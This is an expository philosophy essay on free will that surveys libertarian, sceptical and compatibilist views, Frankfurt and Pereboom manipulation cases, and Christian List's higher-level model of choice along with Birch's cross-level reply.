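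Chance does not always excuse people. A man who swings his fist at a glass table in anger is still to blame when it breaks, even if a random event in his nerves might have weakened the blow. Kane says the businesswoman is likewise responsible for her choice, because one of her efforts succeeded even though chance was an obstacle to each of them.

A naturalist can accept all of this, because it requires only ordinary events in the brain. It does depend on two empirical assumptions, that physics is indeterministic and that brains magnify the indeterminism at the right moments, and nobody has yet shown that the second is true.

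The analogy with the table is inexact, however, because the angry man was trying to do only one thing, while the businesswoman was trying to do two opposite things. She can take responsibility for whichever choice she makes, but nothing she does explains why one effort succeeded rather than the other. Kane has shown that indeterminism need not destroy control, but not that it gives her more control than she would have if her strongest reasons had determined the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that her reasons had causes too, so she is still not the first cause of what she does.

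### O'Connor's agents

Timothy O'Connor and other defenders of agent causation say that the businesswoman herself settles the matter. When Joe throws a rock and breaks a window, the throw causes the breaking and Joe's choice causes the throw. On most theories, an earlier event, such as Joe's thinking it would be fun, causes the choice. According to agent causalists, Joe himself causes it, and nothing causes him to do so. An earlier defender, Roderick Chisholm, compared each human agent to a "prime mover unmoved". O'Connor thinks this power is strongly emergent in sufficiently complex organisms. He also thinks an agent's reasons make some choices more likely without producing them.

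Critics ask what it means for a person, rather than some change in the person, to be a cause. They also doubt that agent causation would help. In the same 2000 work, van Inwagen also used his thought experiment against it. If God replays the night, Ruth herself will cause a call in some replays and a delay in others, and nothing about her will explain the difference. O'Connor can answer that this is what it is for a choice to be up to her. On his view, no earlier fact about Ruth settles the choice, because she settles it at the time by making it. Libertarians are right to want this, but the answer describes the control that people were asking about and does little to explain it.

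Most philosophers assume that naturalists cannot accept agent causation. In *Free Will and Naturalism*, two philosophers who are not naturalists themselves argue otherwise and offer a framework for agent causation that they think naturalists should accept. One way to make agent causation less exotic is to say that things, not events, are the basic causes everywhere, such as when acid dissolves metal or a rock breaks a window. If that is right, agents are not the only things in nature that cause events, although their power still differs from the acid's because they can exercise it in more than one way in exactly the same circumstances.

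Derk Pereboom asks us to suppose that the laws of physics give a certain type of brain event a 30 per cent chance of occurring, and that agents freely decide when it occurs. Over millions of decisions, he argues, it would be a wild coincidence if their choices matched that figure. If they did not, brains would break the known laws of chance. O'Connor can avoid the coincidence by saying that the same tendencies shape both the brain event and the agent's power. But the more closely the agent follows the physical chances, the less she seems to add to Kane's account. Agent causation is therefore consistent with the claim that the natural world is all there is, but it fits much less easily with causal closure, if that means that earlier physical circumstances fix the chances of everything a body does.

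### Mitchell's organisms

The geneticist and neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell starts from biology in *Free Agents* (2023). Even a bacterium swimming towards food is doing something that helps keep it alive, unlike a rolling stone. Over hundreds of millions of years, animals evolved nervous systems that let them remember past events, compare options and plan. Mitchell thinks that the present state of the particles in a brain does not fix exactly what they will do next, and that the brain's organisation, which reflects the animal's history and goals, helps settle it. Random activity can also help by producing new options for the animal to assess.

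Naturalists will find this the easiest of the three accounts to accept. If the brain's organisation is a physical arrangement, it helps fix the chances of what happens next, so Mitchell does not have to deny causal closure. He also explains how an animal comes to have reasons of its own, which the replay argument leaves out.

The replays still raise a problem, and which problem depends on where the randomness comes in. If random activity only affects which options occur to Ruth, and her goals then determine which one she picks, she might owe her call to the luck of having remembered the doctor's night number. If her final selection is also undetermined, Mitchell needs the same answer to van Inwagen as Kane does. Animals could also have evolved memory, planning and goals in a deterministic world, so compatibilists could accept much of what Mitchell says about organisms as sources of their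 own behaviour.

### Making oneself

Robert Sapolsky, another neuroscientist, reached the opposite conclusion from Mitchell in *Determined*, also published in 2023. He traces each action to events in the brain just before it, those events to earlier ones, and so on back beyond the person's birth. The British philosopher Galen Strawson has a similar argument that does not depend on determinism:

1. People do what they do, when they act for reasons, because of the way they are.
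2. So to be ultimately responsible for what she does, a person must be ultimately responsible for the way she is, at least in the mental respects that matter.
3. To be responsible for that, she must have chosen to be that way, and she must have been responsible for the choice.
4. But she made that choice because of the way she was at the time, so she must have been responsible for being that way too, and so on without end.
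5. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

Ruth called partly because she is cautious. She might once have resolved to become more cautious, but she would have done so because she already cared about her health, and the explanation eventually reaches traits she did not choose. Chance doesn't help, because a random change in her character would not be her own doing. A soul doesn't help either, because a soul that chose for reasons would choose according to its nature, and Ruth would have to have made that nature too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this position "impossibilism" because it rules out free will, at least for human beings, in every possible world.

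If Strawson is right, even a richer picture of reality could not include the kind of freedom that the impersonal picture lacks. Adding first-personal facts or basic laws about experience would not let Ruth choose her original character. His argument therefore gives no reason to abandon naturalism, although it counts against a kind of freedom that many people think they have.

Agent causalists will reject the first premise, since they think the way Ruth is does not determine what she chooses. Strawson can reply that if her character and reasons do not explain why she called rather than waited, it is hard to see why she should be praised or blamed for it.

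The other main reply is that people can be responsible for their actions without having made themselves who they are. *Physics of Free Will*, a blog post about a debate between Daniel Dennett and Gregg Caruso, quotes Dennett as saying, "You weren't responsible for becoming an autonomous agent". Dennett thinks others can still hold people responsible for what they do once they have become autonomous. The blogger objects that nobody can be the cause of herself, but Dennett accepts this and denies that it rules out responsibility.

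Dennett also warns against reasoning backwards in this way. The same reasoning would imply that mammals have never existed, since every mammal has a mammal for a mother and there have been only finitely many mammals. But mammals evolved gradually from animals that were not mammals, and no single birth marked the change. He thinks children become responsible just as gradually, as they learn to consider reasons and control themselves, without a first act of self-creation.

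This is a good reason to reject the second premise for ordinary responsibility. A driver who reads messages at the wheel knows the danger and could put the phone away, and people blame him without supposing that he designed his own character. Strawson meant a stronger kind of responsibility, one that would make it sensible to reward people with heaven or punish them with eternal torment in hell. Developing gradually through childhood does not provide that kind, because the child chose neither her temperament nor her teachers.

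## Compatibilist accounts of control and responsibility

Most people would blame a driver who reads messages at the wheel, even though he did not design his own character. Compatibilists try to say what kind of control he had. In Jackson's terms, they need a functional definition of free will that people could meet even if determinism is true. The definition must exclude compulsive hand-washing without being so strict that only a self-created being could meet it, as in Galen Strawson's argument.

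### Doing what one chooses

*The Philosophy of Free Will* (Russell and Deery 2012) explains that classical compatibilists thought their opponents had confused causation with compulsion. A prisoner stays in his cell against his will, but someone who calls a doctor because she wants to is not compelled, even though her desire has causes. Critics replied that small children and dogs also do what they want and respond to rewards and punishments, yet nobody holds them morally responsible.

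These compatibilists also had to explain how Ruth could have done otherwise. According to the conditional analysis, which PhilPapers traces to David Hume, she could have waited if and only if she would have waited had she chosen to. That conditional may well be true even if the past and the laws of nature guaranteed that she would choose to call.

But suppose that a man is so afraid of needles that he cannot bring himself to accept an injection. If he had chosen to accept it, he would have held out his arm, so on this analysis he could have accepted it. That seems wrong, because he could not make the choice. A compatibilist can add that the person must also have been able to choose otherwise, but must then analyse that ability too. If it means that he would have chosen the injection had he wanted it enough, the same question arises about whether he could have wanted it enough. Kittle (2015),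 in *Free will and the ability to do otherwise*, agrees with the consensus that the simple analysis fails. Schlosser, in *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended*, still thinks a conditional account of the abilities to act and to choose otherwise can withstand the standard objections.

Other compatibilists, including Kadri Vihvelin, Michael Smith and Michael Fara, compare abilities to dispositions such as fragility. A glass can be fragile even if the past and the laws of nature guarantee that it never breaks. Simple conditionals fail for dispositions too. *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (Turyn 2026) repeats Lewis's example of a sorcerer who would toughen a glass the moment anything struck it. The glass is fragile now, though it would not break if struck. Similarly, a man in handcuffs still has the ability to shake hands, but the handcuffs prevent him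 from using it.

This is a better account of abilities, and it lets the compatibilist say that the phobic man lacks the ability to choose in light of his reasons, or that fear blocks this ability. Incompatibilists can accept this account and still ask whether Ruth could have *used* her ability to wait, given everything that was true that night.

### The intervener who does nothing

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that responsibility did not require being able to do otherwise. He imagines that a man called Black wants Jones to do something and can tell from Jones's face what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him do it, perhaps by hypnosis or by tampering with his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never interferes. Jones could not have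 done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

Frankfurt concluded that a threat excuses someone when it explains why he acted, and that people were wrong to think it excuses him merely because it left him no alternative. If he had already decided to do what the threat demanded, and acted on that decision without regard to the threat, he has no excuse.

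One reply is that Jones still had a small alternative, since he could have shown the sign that would have prompted Black to act. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls this the "flicker of freedom" response. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet pressed a more serious objection. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, the story assumes that his decision has a determining cause, and no incompatibilist will agree that he is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee his decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise.

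Gregg Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* describes a case that Pereboom designed to avoid this dilemma. Joe is thinking of cheating on his taxes. He will refrain only if he first pays a certain amount of attention to his moral reasons, which he can do at any time, and even then he might cheat. Without his knowledge, a neuroscientist has fitted his brain with a device that will make him cheat if he becomes that attentive. Joe never becomes that attentive, and he cheats on his own. Nothing determined his choice, because he could have paid more attention at any moment. He had that alternative, but he did not know that it would save him from blame.

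Frankfurt's cases make it hard to believe that people are responsible because they have alternatives, though not every compatibilist is persuaded. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, written by a compatibilist, argues that people who begin with the commonsense view have no good reason to abandon it. The cases also don't establish compatibilism. Pereboom accepts that responsibility depends on where an action comes from, but argues that if determinism is true, nobody is the right sort of source.

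### Endorsement and responsiveness to reasons

Frankfurt's 1971 account of the right sort of source starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want the drug and also want not to be moved by that desire. If he takes it anyway, he acts against his own will, unlike a contented addict. On this theory, Ruth acts freely if the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by.

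However, the higher desire may be no more her own than the lower one. De Marco and Cyr retell two stories by the philosopher Alfred Mele in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Chuck has deliberately trained himself to enjoy cruelty without misgivings, and he kills a man. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth, but while she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and replace them with Chuck's. She wakes with a surprising desire to kill a neighbour, finds that it fits all her values, and kills him. Frankfurt held that only what goes on in the agent's mind around the time of the action matters, so he would have to judge Sally as he judges Chuck, though many people would judge them differently.

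John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza instead require "guidance control". The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that the person would recognise a good enough reason to act differently and, in at least some circumstances, act on it. If Ruth had remembered that a doctor was staying next door, she would have knocked on his door instead of telephoning. The man who fears needles might refuse the injection even to save his life, because panic rather than deliberation produces his refusal. Jones passes the test despite Black, because the test applies to the ordinary deliberation that led to his decision.

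Fischer and Ravizza add that the process must be the person's own, which depends partly on how he came to see himself as an agent. This might explain why Sally is not responsible. But they acknowledge that somebody could manipulate a person into seeing himself in the required way. They also need a principled way to say when two decisions come from the same process. Otherwise, they could classify the processes as the same or different to get whichever verdict they wanted.

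Daniel Dennett, like Mitchell, traces this kind of control to evolution, but he thinks it could exist in a deterministic world. Human beings can discuss their reasons with one another and plan against their own weaknesses, as when a driver who knows he is easily distracted locks his phone in the boot. Dennett thinks determinism frightens people because they picture it as something like a puppeteer. But the past does not control people as a puppeteer would, because it has no plans for them and does not watch what they do in order to correct them.

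This is a good account of something that people want and that evolution could have produced. Its weak point is desert. A driver's ability to plan ahead explains why blaming him may make him more careful, but critics ask why it would make him *deserve* to suffer. Dennett answers that everyone gains from living in a society whose members hold one another to account. That justifies the practice, but it may not justify the belief that the driver deserves to suffer.

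### Doing and happening

All these accounts describe a person's control from the outside. In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel (1986) argues that actions seem to vanish when people look at the world from the outside. They find nerve impulses, chemical reactions and movements of bone and muscle, and adding sensations and feelings does not bring the actions back, because "there is only what happens." The puzzle extends beyond free will, since it applies even to a spider's activity.

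People also want to be sure that hidden influences aren't making their choices for them. *Freedom, Transparency and the Public Sphere* (1998) presents Nagel's point as a dilemma. To rule out such influences, a person has to keep stepping back to learn more about why her reasons move her. Eventually she sees herself so objectively that there are no choices left, only different courses the world might take. Nagel had no solution. In *A Passion for the Beyond*, Williams notes that Nagel ends his chapter on free will by remarking that "nothing approaching the truth has yet been said on this subject", and says that a more confident philosopher would have begun with it.

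#### Resentment

Nagel was responding partly to P. F. Strawson, Galen's father. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) starts from how much people mind what others feel towards them. If someone treads on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he meant to injure me, but I will resent it far less. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness belong to what Strawson calls the participant attitude, which people take towards those they deal with as fellow human beings. In the objective attitude, they see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. They may pity or fear him, but they cannot really quarrel or reason with him.

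Some excuses, such as "He was pushed", remove resentment of a particular injury but leave the participant attitude in place. Others, such as "He's only a child", lead people to take the objective attitude toward the person himself. Strawson argues that determinism would provide neither kind of excuse, because it does not imply that every injury is an accident and cannot imply that everyone is abnormal.

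He also thinks that people could not live with one another entirely in the objective attitude, whatever theory they came to believe. They can adopt it for a while, as a relief from "the strains of involvement", but doing so permanently would isolate them. If they could choose, he says, it would be rational to decide by what human life would gain or lose, which does not depend on whether determinism is true.

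The American philosopher Gary Watson used the case of Robert Harris, an exceptionally cruel murderer, to test Strawson's view that our attitudes toward wrongdoers are immune to facts about their history. People who learn how badly Harris suffered as a child often feel torn, though they remain horrified by what he did. Watson concluded that Strawson's view is not obviously true.

Nagel argued that ordinary excuses already involve stepping back to look at the causes of an action, and that nothing prevents a person from stepping back further. Strawson shows that people will go on treating one another as agents, but this does not answer Nagel, because someone may be unable to stop resenting a colleague and still wonder whether the resentment is justified. Strawson's better point is that seeing an action as an event with causes is not the same as seeing the agent as deranged. A neurologist can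 understand how her husband's brain works and still be right to be angry that he lied to her.

#### A physical system that decides

The philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael addresses the outside view in *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016). Carl Hoefer's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews divides the book into a part on worries from biology and psychology and a part on physical determinism. Ismael begins with how a body can govern itself. A human brain gathers information, keeps track of its own situation and past, and uses this to settle what the body does next. On her view, the person who decides is this whole self-governing system, so we should not expect to find a separate decider among the neurons.

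Deng and Landsman note in *Does physics make us free?* that Ismael restricts herself to classical physics, in which the universe is deterministic. The laws of classical physics work equally well in both directions of time. If the state of the world before Ruth's birth fixes that she calls the doctor, the state of the world tomorrow equally fixes that she called, yet nobody thinks that tomorrow makes her call. Ismael concludes that the laws alone do not support the idea that the past forces people to act as they do. An incompatibilist can reply that the past differs from the future because Ruth can still affect tomorrow but not the year 1900.

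Ismael gives a good answer to Nagel's question about action. Ruth's deciding is something that happens, but it is also something she does, because it is the working of a system that weighs her reasons and controls her movements. A simpler version of this answer would work for the spider. Ismael's answer does not satisfy Nagel's wish to stand behind every influence on oneself. But satisfying that wish would require a person to choose without any standpoint, character or values, and it is hard to see how that would be control.

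### Pereboom's four cases

Pereboom thinks that all these compatibilist conditions fall short. In four stories, Professor Plum decides to kill a woman called White for his own advantage. Plum is often selfish but not always, he endorses the desire that moves him, he could have resisted it, and his reasoning responds to reasons. Only the cause of his decision changes:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to reason. This makes his reasoning more selfish than it would have been, and guarantees that he will decide to kill.
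2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life, so that he would reason this way in these circumstances.
3. His community trained him to reason this way before he was old enough to resist.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom then argues as follows:

1. Plum is not responsible in Case 1, in the sense of deserving blame.
2. No difference between Case 1 and Case 2 could make him responsible in the second, and the same is true of Cases 2 and 3, and of Cases 3 and 4.
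3. So Plum is not responsible in Case 4.
4. The best explanation is that in every case, factors beyond his control determined his decision.

Pereboom thinks it makes no difference that other people intended the result in the earlier cases, because Plum would be no more to blame if a machine that had formed by chance had done the same thing to his brain.

#### Blaming the first Plum

Compatibilists who take what Michael McKenna calls the "hard line" reject premise 1. McKenna argues that people should start from Case 4, which describes an ordinary agent in a deterministic world. An open-minded person does not yet know whether that agent is responsible, so if the four cases are alike, she should be equally undecided about Case 1. McKenna also points to new parents and religious converts. They sometimes report that their values changed radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, yet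 people still hold them responsible.

Pereboom replies that an open-minded person should be willing to learn from Case 1, as from any clear example. This is fair, but she might also learn from Case 4, and she need not trust her reaction to a strange story about brain technology more than her reaction to ordinary life. Pereboom says in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that the argument is not "rationally coercive" and that a compatibilist with different intuitions is not irrational.

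#### Finding a difference

"Soft-line" compatibilists reject premise 2. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that Plum is not exercising agency at all when someone manipulates him directly. Fischer suggests that the reasoning in Case 1 is not Plum's own.

Pereboom answers by making the intervention more like everyday influences. A bad smell can make people judge others more harshly, and news that the home team lost can make a fan behave badly, but these people remain agents. Pereboom supposes that the scientists add exactly 15 units of selfishness, the least that will guarantee that Plum murders White. If Plum had just heard about an unexpectedly large pay rise, the murder would have required 16 units, so with 15 he would have spared White. Plum's reasoning therefore still responds to circumstances.

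Turyn proposes that the button "masks" Plum's ability to decide for reasons, as bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility. Plum still has the ability, but his decision results less fully from it. Determinism is not a mask, because if it were, it would mask a slightly fragile glass's fragility whenever the glass happened to survive a fall, which is absurd. Turyn says that the disappointed fan either could have taken precautions or is a little less to blame than he would otherwise be.

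This gives a plausible reason to excuse Plum in Case 1, but not in Case 2, where the scientists finished their work before he had any abilities to interfere with. Turyn accepts that Plum is responsible there. In another of Mele's stories, a goddess arranges a fertilised egg so that the resulting man will perform a certain action thirty years later. Soft-line compatibilists will probably have to accept that this man is responsible too. It is uncomfortable to blame a man for doing exactly what somebody designed him to do, but less so if he has reasoned normally all his life.

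De Marco and Cyr describe a case that complicates Pereboom's explanation. Suppose psychologists give a kind woman a killer's values, but it remains undetermined until the last moment whether she will kill one neighbour, kill another, or faint. Many people would still excuse her, so perhaps people excuse Plum because of the manipulation and not because of determinism. A sceptic can instead take the case as evidence that indeterminism does not make people responsible either.

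### Life without deserved blame

Pereboom sides with the sceptic. He also rejects libertarianism, partly because he thinks agent causation does not fit the best physical theories, and concludes that nobody is responsible in the sense of "basic desert". Someone who deserves blame in this sense deserves it just for having knowingly done wrong, whether or not blaming them does any good.

He thinks someone who believes in determinism can still deliberate, as long as she is not certain what she will do, does not believe that anything she regards as settled rules out any of the options, and believes that her deliberation will make a difference. Van Inwagen had imagined a man in a room with two doors who knows that one is locked but not which. The man cannot sensibly deliberate about which door to leave by, because he does not believe that he would succeed in leaving by whichever door he judged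 best. Ruth, by contrast, believed that she would call if she decided it was best, so she could deliberate even if the outcome was already fixed.

The purpose of blame would change to protecting other people, repairing the relationship and helping the wrongdoer improve. A friend could still ask him, "Do you think it was the right thing to do?" for these reasons. "You ought not to have done that" would no longer be a fair demand if determinism means that he could not have avoided it. But people could still recommend that he act differently in future, and their recommendation might help cause him to do so.

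Pereboom compares dangerous criminals to carriers of a serious infectious disease. A society may quarantine carriers even if they are not to blame for their illness, but it should try to cure them and may not treat them more harshly than safety requires. By the same reasoning, a state could detain a violent man, but it would have to try to rehabilitate him and could not make his life worse merely to punish him. For some minor crimes, the state might be justified only in monitoring the offender. Pereboom prefers this approach to punishing people whenever doing so deters crime, which might justify framing an innocent person. But his comparison raises a similar worry, because authorities may quarantine a carrier who has done nothing wrong. Someone who believes in desert can object that a dangerous person who has committed no crime does not deserve to be locked up, but Pereboom needs a different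 reason not to detain him.

Pereboom agrees with P. F. Strawson that taking the objective attitude to everyone would ruin personal relationships, but denies that sceptics have to take it. Resentment involves the belief that its target deserves it, but a person who has been hurt can feel disappointment or sorrow without that belief. Even fury has a place in self-defence, since people "share" it "with bears and wolves". Pereboom expects living this way to be better on the whole, but admits that nobody yet has the evidence to show it.

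Caruso defends a similar view in a new book, *How to Live Well Without Free Will*. In episode 369 of his podcast Mindscape, Carroll (2026) says that Caruso thinks people make choices and states should enforce their laws, but rejects the idea that wrongdoers deserve punishment. Carroll, who believes in free will, says that he and Caruso differ over some terminology but are not far apart on substance. That may be true of the two of them, and of the question of whether Ruth chose to call the doctor. But a compatibilist who thinks a murderer should suffer even if the suffering protects nobody and improves nothing disagrees with Caruso about how to treat people, not only about what to call free will.

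## Choice as a higher-level fact

Many compatibilists either deny that free will requires alternative possibilities or explain them by what a person would have done if she had chosen differently. List, who also argued for first-personal facts, thinks both approaches weaken free will too much. He agrees with libertarians that a person who chooses freely really could have chosen otherwise. But he thinks this is possible even if the laws of physics are deterministic, so he calls his position "compatibilist libertarianism".

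List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, is dissatisfied with accounts based on general abilities because he wants to explain what people can do on a particular occasion. He gives the example of a pianist who normally plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. She still has the general ability to play it, but there is little she can do to play better at that audition.

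### Three conditions and an argument from science

Graham (2020), in *Why Free Will Is Real*, a review of List's book of the same name, sets out the three conditions that List considers necessary and together sufficient for free will:

1. Intentional agency: the agent pursues goals, guided by beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: when she acts freely, two or more actions are possible for her.
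3. Mental causation: her intentions cause her actions.

A sceptic needs to defeat only one of these. Someone who expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs and desires rejects the first, determinism seems to rule out the second, and Kim's exclusion argument threatens the third. List answers Kim by treating causes as difference-makers. More generally, he thinks the sceptics are looking for free will at the wrong level. Unemployment doesn't appear in quantum mechanics either, but it is a real social and economic fact, and economists study it. List says that questions about choice should likewise go to those who study human behaviour.

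He develops this comparison into an indispensability argument:

1. The best explanations of human behaviour depict people as agents who choose between alternatives and control what they do. These explanations cannot do without this picture, and the picture is compatible with the rest of science.
2. If the best explanations of something cannot do without a property, and the property is compatible with the rest of science, there is reason, at least for now, to think it real.
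3. So there is reason to think that agency, alternatives and control are real.

Premise 2 states the usual reason for believing in particles and magnetic fields. In support of premise 1, List describes asking one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and another, the next day, to take him to King's Cross. It is extremely hard to say in physical terms what the two journeys have in common, but anyone can see that each driver understood where List wanted to go and had a reason to take him there. Economists also assume that people have sets of options. Adding an option can change what an economist predicts people will do, even if nobody chooses the new one. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) applies the three conditions to AI systems. He would credit a system with free will only if viewing it as a choosing agent explained its behaviour clearly better than not doing so.

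The argument is stronger for beliefs and intentions than for alternatives. The philosopher Gideon Rosen asked whether these sciences might need only the options that people *think* they have. List replies that decision theorists distinguish the options a person really has from the smaller set she considers. This is a good answer to Rosen. But when an economist says that a shopper could have bought oranges, she may mean only that the shop had oranges and that he would have got some if he had chosen them. That can be true in a deterministic world, and it seems to be all the economist needs. List considers such conditional options too weak for free will, but he has to show that the sciences require something stronger.

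Unlike unemployment, choice appears to conflict with physical determinism, which seems to leave a person only one possible future. List therefore has to show that choice and determinism are compatible, which he does with a formal model.

### Tea or coffee

Suppose Ruth is deciding at eight one morning whether to have tea or coffee, and a minute later she is making one of them. At eight, she and her kitchen could be in any of four complete physical states, and in all four she is deciding. The laws of physics take each state to exactly one later state.

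| Physical state at 8:00 | Physical state at 8:01 | What Ruth does |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a*′ | deliberates, then makes tea |
| *b* | *b*′ | deliberates, then makes tea |
| *c* | *c*′ | deliberates, then makes coffee |
| *d* | *d*′ | deliberates, then makes coffee |

A history assigns a state to each moment, and the laws here allow four physical histories. Determinism holds if any two possible histories that agree up to some moment also agree at every later moment. These four satisfy that definition because each starts in a different state.

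List then describes the same morning at the agent's level. This description includes what people think and do and their large-scale surroundings, such as the jar of coffee on the shelf, but no particles. A mapping, σ, takes each physical state to the agent-level state that it realizes:

- σ(*a*) = σ(*b*) = σ(*c*) = σ(*d*) = deliberating
- σ(*a*′) = σ(*b*′) = making tea
- σ(*c*′) = σ(*d*′) = making coffee

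The agent-level facts supervene on the physical facts, but several physical states can realize the same agent-level state. When List applies σ to the four physical histories, he gets only two agent-level histories, one in which deliberating is followed by tea and one in which it is followed by coffee.

He defines possibility the same way at both levels. One history is accessible from another at a given time if the two agree up to that time. Something is possible in a history at that time if it happens in at least one accessible history.

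Suppose Ruth is actually in state *a*. At eight, the only physical history accessible from hers is her own, so the morning can physically continue in only one way. But both agent-level histories begin with her deliberating, so each is accessible from the other. At the agent's level, making tea and making coffee are each possible.

List says incompatibilists rely on a "linking assumption" that if only one future is physically possible, then only one action is possible for the agent. In this model the assumption is false. He thinks indeterministic physics would not help establish free will either, because chance physical processes can underlie a deterministic higher level. A deterministic psychology would refute his view, but he considers one unlikely because researchers who study the influence of genes, upbringing and education usually explain only part of the variation in people's behaviour.

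#### What the judge meant by "could"

Critics mostly accept the mathematics but question whether it describes what is possible *for Ruth*. List draws support from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued in 1977 that "can" always means "can, in view of certain facts", and that context determines which facts. She imagined a judge who wonders whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A philosopher tells him that the question makes no sense, because the murderer could not have done anything else given the whole situation. Kratzer says the philosopher has misunderstood the judge, who had only certain aspects of the situation in mind. List takes these to be the aspects that a good theory of human agency would mention.

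Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, argues that people also use "can" in a way that determinism threatens. Suppose Afia hesitated between law and physics, chose physics, and later won a Nobel Prize. Someone who asks whether she could have become a lawyer may want to know whether she had the talent, or whether a legal career was consistent with her state of mind at the time, which is roughly List's sense of "can". But they may also be asking whether any course of events that ended in a legal career was open to her. If her actual physical state made it inevitable that she would choose physics, the answer to this last question is no. Menges finds this use of "can" just as natural as List's. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses a simple probabilistic model to argue, from assumptions that List accepts, that physical determinism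 rules out alternatives at the agent's level.

Kratzer's theory explains why the judge and the philosopher talk past each other, but it cannot settle which reading matters for free will. An incompatibilist can accept the theory and still say that freedom depends on what someone can do in view of everything that has already happened.

### Birch's cross-level argument

Graham's one complaint about List's book is that it leaves out van Inwagen's consequence argument. List discusses the argument separately in *What's wrong with the consequence argument*, where he says it involves a "category mistake". The argument combines physical descriptions of the past and the laws with claims about what agents have a choice about, and List thinks these belong to different levels.

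In *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, Birch (2020) rebuilds the argument within an expanded version of List's model. He first objects that List's definition of agent-level possibility begs the question, because it allows only the agent-level past to limit what Ruth can do, whereas incompatibilists think the physical past limits it too. Birch therefore leaves agent-level accessibility undefined.

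He then pairs physical histories with agent-level histories and calls each pair a "world". Some of these worlds violate the mapping, for example by pairing *a*′ with coffee. Two bridging principles connect the levels:

1. One world is agentially accessible from another at a given time if and only if its agent-level history is agentially accessible from the other's and its physical history is physically accessible from the other's.
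2. A proposition is agentially possible in a world at a given time if and only if it is true in some world that is agentially accessible from it at that time. The proposition may be about the physical level, the agent's level or both.

Birch can now use van Inwagen's letter N with an exact meaning. N*p* says that it is not agentially possible for *p* to be false. His argument has three main premises:

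- Fixed past: N*p* holds when *p* describes the initial physical state.
- Fixed laws: N*p* holds when *p* states the laws of physics.
- Fixed mapping: N*p* holds when *p* says which agent-level states the physical states realize.

If determinism is true, the initial state, the laws and the mapping together entail everything Ruth does. Birch's versions of van Inwagen's rules are valid under his definitions, so he can conclude that no other action was agentially possible for her.

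If the initial state in the tea example is *a*, a world in which Ruth makes coffee must differ from the actual one in at least one of three ways. It might start in *c* or *d*, but the fixed-past premise rules that out. It might start in *a* and go to *c*′, but *a* leads to *a*′ under the actual laws. Or it might go from *a* to *a*′, with *a*′ realizing the making of coffee, but that would violate the mapping. Ruth therefore makes coffee in no accessible world, so she could only have made tea.

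List can reply that Birch has changed the meaning of "can". List thinks that what an agent can do is a fact at the level of agents, not one of the fine-grained facts about particles. Birch answers that people often use "can" about physical events. For example, someone may truly say that she can try to stop a virus from spreading but cannot stop it from mutating. *No Easy Compatibilism* gives the similar example of an electron in the collider at CERN. Someone who put it there by pressing a button may well have had a choice about whether it was there. Birch also denies that everyday language should limit which formal frameworks philosophers use.

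These examples answer the charge of a category mistake, but they do not establish the first bridging principle. List can accept that nobody has a choice about how a virus mutates and still deny that every particle in Ruth's brain limits what she can do. Birch allows that a compatibilist can avoid the conclusion by rejecting the bridging principles, though he expects many to be reluctant to do so.

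*No Easy Compatibilism* argues that by rejecting them, List tacitly gives up either the fixed past or the fixed laws without explaining why this is better than what traditional compatibilists do. In the example, he gives up the fixed physical past, because under the actual laws Ruth makes coffee only if she starts in *c* or *d*. His position therefore resembles that of compatibilists who say that if someone had acted differently, the past would have been slightly different too. List can add that the differences would have been too small to matter at the agent's level, but the past would still have been different.

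### Whether the openness is only ignorance

Someone who knew that Ruth was in state *a* could predict that she would make tea. Coffee may therefore seem to have been "possible" only in the sense that people who could not see her neurons could not rule it out.

List replies that his definition doesn't mention what anyone knows. The agent-level state of deliberating does not determine what happens next, however much an observer knows about the particles. He also doubts that the physical level must be decisive, since there may be no lowest level. He and Marcus Pivato showed that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent.

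List is right that this is not ordinary ignorance. A playing card's being red leaves open whether it is a heart or a diamond, whether or not anyone has looked at it. But a red card lying face down already has one suit, and it does not have two possible suits in any interesting sense just because its colour is compatible with both. List can reply that we need to attribute choices to people, but not to cards, to explain what they do. The indispensability argument then has to show that the openness in Ruth's case amounts to choice, because the formal model applies equally well to systems that choose nothing.

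*Compatibilist Libertarianism* (Wright, 2022) raises a similar difficulty, using the example of a machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if the atom goes through, and a green light if it hits the surface around the slit. The machine is physically deterministic, but nothing the scientists can observe before a firing determines which light will come on. On List's definition, either light is possible. Suppose the scientists then add a detector that measures each atom after its release, and find that its readings perfectly predict the light. If they know that an atom will go through, Wright thinks they can no longer sensibly say that the green light could come on.

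He makes the same point about a man in London who thinks on Friday that he could visit a friend in Manchester the next day, but stays at home. If physics had already settled that the atoms of the man's body would be in London on Saturday, it is hard to believe he could have gone, because he could not have left his body behind. List might answer that the detector changes the question from what the visible arrangement allows to what the atom's exact motion allows. But List still needs a reason to think the first question is the right one about freedom.

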